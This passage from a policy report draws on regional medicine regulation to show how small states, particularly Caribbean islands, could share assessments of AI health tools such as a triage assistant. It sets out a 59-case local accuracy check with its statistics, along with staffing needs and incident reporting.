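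After the unit recommends a product, the company must report changes to it, and the unit can suspend or withdraw the recommendation if the company doesn't. In DIA Global Forum's *Healthy People, Healthy Spaces, Healthy Caribbean* (2023), the unit's manager, Rian Extavour, explained that during the pandemic it told governments when WHO approved a longer shelf life for a vaccine, so that they did not throw away usable doses. An AI laboratory would have to send such notices far more often, because developers change software more frequently than drug companies change medicines.

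### How southern African regulators divide the work

ZaZiBoNa is named after Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, whose medicines regulators first met for joint reviews in Windhoek in October 2013, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*. All 16 SADC countries now take part in some form, but only nine have enough capacity to be active members. The members do the reviews themselves, and the scheme has no central office that accepts applications.

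*Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* sets out the procedure:

1. A company applies to at least two countries and pays a fee in each.
2. Assessors from one country write the first review, and assessors from another check it.
3. Assessors from all the active members discuss the review.
4. The group produces a report with a recommendation and a single list of questions for the company.
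5. Each country decides whether to register the medicine.

WHO checks the quality of the reviews, as *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe* notes. By December 2021 the group had assessed 333 applications, taking a median of 12 months to reach a recommendation, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*. The group's process was much faster than some members' national procedures.

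Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman studied the scheme's first five years in a 2025 paper, which Medical Brief's *SADC harmonised medicines regulatory initiative a lesson for Africa* summarises. By June 2022 the seven regulators in the study had registered 152 of the 235 products assessed in those years, or 65%. The median time from recommendation to registration was five months, against a target of three, and the slowest took 14. Delays occur partly because countries send the joint questions to the company at different times, according to *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices*. The company then cannot enter all the markets together, although that was one of its reasons for applying jointly.

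Each joint recommendation cost $2,768. The total for 235 products was about $650,000, or roughly $4,300 for each product that reached registration. The $2,768 covers the joint scheme's operating costs and may leave out the salaries of the assessors, who work for the national regulators. It also excludes most of the cost of producing the evidence, because the company has already paid for the laboratory work and clinical trials. An AI laboratory usually has to produce its own evidence, so its members should not expect assessments at this price.

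Late national decisions are a common problem. Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*, reviewed 19 studies and documents on such schemes. Eight described delays in national registration after a joint recommendation, and seven mentioned the lack of binding decisions or full reliance. In East Africa, the median time for the joint review itself fell from 553 days to 259. Binding decisions would remove the delay in national registration, but they would also take away a government's chance to notice that a product doesn't suit its patients, and that chance matters more for AI than for most medicines.

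### Why a finding about AI may not apply elsewhere

A tablet that passed review in Canada contains the same chemical in Barbados, so Caribbean reviewers mainly have to check that it is the same tablet and can survive the heat. A triage assistant that passed a test in Canada may have the same name and underlying model in Barbados but answer in another language, use a different list of clinics, and advise people who wait longer before they call a doctor.

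Kalkar and colleagues would therefore attach each finding to a particular service or decision process, not to a developer or a family of models. For the triage assistant, the table adapts their list of what an evaluator should record and adds the languages, the number of cases and an expiry rule.

| What the testers should state | Why the ministry needs it |
|---|---|
| Version, components and connected systems | A newer model or a different filter may give other answers |
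| Data, documents and tools the assistant uses | The island's copy will use its own list of clinics |
| Languages, and who wrote the cases | Translated cases may lack the words that local patients use |
| Users, and who makes the final decision | A nurse may catch a mistake that a patient at home would follow |
| Purpose, with permitted and excluded uses | A test on adults shows little about advice for a feverish baby |
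| Number of cases, and what counted as a serious error | An assistant can be 98% correct and still miss every heart attack |
| Safeguards and human checks in place during the test | The island may not have the staff for the same checks |
| What the testers left out | The ministry may have to test that part itself |
| Date, and which changes require a new test | The ministry has to know when the finding expires |

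The ministry can mark each row as the same, different or unknown. Suppose the laboratory tested version 4.2 in English, with nurses reading every answer, and the island wants to give version 4.2 to patients at home in the national language. The ministry would mark the version as the same and the language and users as different.

The ministry can treat each finding in the report differently. If the island's copy runs on the same software with the same accounts and storage, the ministry could recognise the finding that one patient cannot read another's records. It could rely on the English results as evidence that the assistant has sound medical knowledge. It needs its own evidence on the assistant's accuracy in the national language.

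### A local check with 59 cases

The ministry first has to define the error it is looking for, which in this case is telling someone who needs an ambulance to wait. Staff draw 59 patients at random from last year's emergency records and remove their names. For each patient, a nurse writes a message that person might have typed, and two doctors confirm that the right advice is to call an ambulance. The ministry then sends each message to the assistant once. Clinicians read the answers because automated scoring is unreliable in some languages.

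If the assistant made this error in 5% of such cases, it would get any one case right with a probability of 0.95. The probability that it gets n independent cases right is

0.95ⁿ

An assistant with an error rate of 5% or more has at most a 0.051 probability of answering 58 cases safely and a 0.048 probability of answering 59 safely, so 59 is the smallest number of cases that brings this probability below 0.05. If all 59 answers are safe, the ministry can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

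If the ministry wants to allow one error, it has to add the probability of exactly one:

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

This probability falls below 0.05 at 93 cases. A good product is more likely to pass the longer test. An assistant that errs in 1% of cases has a 55% chance of making no errors in 59 cases, but a 76% chance of making at most one in 93.

The ministry must choose between the two tests before it starts. If it tests 59 cases, sees one error and then adds 34 more cases in the hope of still passing the assistant, the chance of passing an assistant with a 5% error rate rises to about 7.5%.

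Even a test that finds no errors leaves room for many mistakes. If 400 people a year with emergencies ask the assistant for advice, an error rate just under 5% would mean almost 20 of them get the wrong answer. To bring the limit down to 1%, the ministry would need about 300 cases without an error, as in the data-leak test. Whether 5% is acceptable also depends on what patients do now. If they call a telephone line that misses one emergency in ten, the assistant may still save lives.

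The calculation fails if the cases do not represent the patients. Suppose a quarter of patients speak the dialect of the outer villages, and the assistant gives dangerous advice in 30% of their emergencies but never makes this error with anyone else. The overall error rate is 7.5%, but if the nurses all write in the capital's dialect, the assistant will pass every time. Hospital records also leave out people who stayed at home and died, so the ministry should add some cases from the death register.

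Dependent cases cause a different problem. A nurse who is short of time might write 12 stories and reword each one four or five times. If the assistant gets every version of a story right or every version wrong, the ministry has only 12 independent cases. Even if the assistant gets all 12 right, the ministry can conclude only that the error rate is below 22%.

The result also expires when the developer changes the assistant. By then the developer will have received all 59 messages, so the contract should forbid it to train on them, and the ministry should replace some of the cases before each retest.

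Two clinicians who each spend three minutes on every answer need about six hours between them to judge all 59. Writing the cases takes longer, perhaps a week for two nurses. The check cannot replace the laboratory's work, because 59 messages would almost certainly miss a data leak that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

### What has to stay at home

PAHO wrote its toolkit for small states that import their medicines. It advises them to start with only three functions: deciding which products may enter the market, licensing and inspecting importers and pharmacies, and watching for harm after products are in use. Laboratory testing is not one of the three. A state can share it or pay another country to do it, but PAHO wants a formal agreement in place before the need arises. PAHO thinks each state must watch for harm itself, however, ideally with at least one employee working on it full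 time.

For AI, a small government needs at least four things of its own.

The first is someone to frame the question. Testers can work on "How often does version 4.2 tell adults with a heart attack to wait, if they write in the national language and nobody checks the answer?", but "Is this assistant safe?" is too vague for any laboratory. One of the ministry's two machine-learning employees could learn to write such requests and read the laboratory's reports. This person should also keep a list of the AI systems that clinics already use. PAHO's first step for medicines is a similar inventory, because a ministry can't withdraw a product it doesn't know about.

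The government also needs people who know the language and the setting, though they don't have to be employees. Ten nurses and doctors who each give the ministry three days a year would be enough for the local check and for reviewing complaints. Some should come from outside the capital.

Third, the ministry needs the power to refuse or withdraw a system. A law or contract must let it switch the assistant off without first proving in court that the assistant caused a death. The ministry also needs a fallback. If it closed the old telephone line when the assistant arrived, it may keep a dangerous system running because it has no alternative. It could approve the assistant for one clinic for six months before closing the telephone line.

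Finally, patients and staff need a way to report incidents in their own language, and someone has to read the reports. PAHO warns that collecting reports nobody analyses can be worse than collecting none, because the public loses trust and the government may be liable for a danger it had been told about.

Voluntary reports miss many cases. If the assistant fails five people in a month and each failure has a 10% chance of reaching the ministry, the ministry has a 41% chance of hearing about at least one. Extavour describes how a private doctor may note a vaccine reaction in the patient's file and never tell the government. The emergency department could find more failures by asking every patient on arrival whether they had consulted the assistant and what it advised.

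The ministry should send its reports to the shared laboratory, which can compare them with those of other countries. Thirty strange answers across ten countries are harder to dismiss as chance than three on one island. The Caribbean system had shared 742 product safety reports with its members by June 2025. In one case a company used it to report a fake version of its COVID-19 medicine. The unit put the company in touch with the country's regulator, which then acted against unauthorised imports. The unit relies on countries for information and does no field investigations itself, so Extavour would like a safety officer on every island.

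### Malta's certificate for AI

Malta, with just over half a million people, tried to certify AI by itself. In 2018 its parliament created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, at first mainly to certify blockchain products. In 2019 the government extended the plan to AI and presented it as the world's first national AI certification programme. Applying was voluntary for companies. Private auditors approved by the authority would examine each system, and the authority would decide whether to certify it.

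Few companies sought certification, even for blockchain products, and it is unclear whether any AI system completed the process. Companies had to pay for an audit, no other government had promised to accept the certificate, and they could sell their products in Malta without it. Using private auditors meant the authority did not have to hire every specialist itself, but it did not create demand for certification.

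The authority later added a sandbox, in which companies can develop a product under its guidance before they seek full approval. The authority now also has a leading role in enforcing the EU's AI Act in Malta. Unlike the voluntary scheme, the Act is compulsory for companies, and its rules apply in 26 other countries. A small state that wants its own AI certificate should first ask its neighbours whether they would accept it.

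### Regional plans for AI

Southeast Asia, Africa and the Caribbean all have institutions that could support shared assessments, but their plans for AI are at an early stage.

| Region | What already operates | What governments or regional bodies have announced or drafted for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | Singapore's institute, which tests models and has helped lead every joint exercise | An AI safety network for ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, agreed in 2025 |
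| Africa | Joint medicine reviews, and Kenya's AI institute | The African Union's AI strategy of 2024, and a declaration in Kigali in April 2025 that proposed a $60 billion fund |
| Caribbean | The shared medicine reviews | A regional policy roadmap, prepared with UNESCO |

The ASEAN network comes closest to what the island needs, because one of its members can already test models in several of the region's languages. But its announced purpose is broader cooperation on AI safety, and it was set up without a procedure for submitting a product for assessment. The African and Caribbean documents deal mostly with policy, skills and investment. None of the three plans gave members a right like the one in Article 84 of the EU's AI Act to request tests.

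The history of the African Medicines Agency suggests how long a formal body might take to set up. African governments began to align their medicine rules under a joint programme in 2009. They endorsed the idea of an agency in 2015 and adopted its treaty in 2019, and the treaty entered into force in November 2021. By December 2025, 31 countries had ratified it. But regulators were working together before the treaty, and some countries that have not ratified it still take part in joint reviews, according to Ismail and colleagues.

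Ministries could start sharing reviews of AI tools as the four ZaZiBoNa regulators did for medicines. Suppose four island governments are considering the same triage assistant. One ministry reads the foreign laboratory's report and writes a first review, and a second ministry checks that review. All four agree on a single list of questions and send it to the developer on the same day. Each ministry then tests the assistant on 59 cases in its own language and decides for itself, within 60 days, whether its patients may use it.
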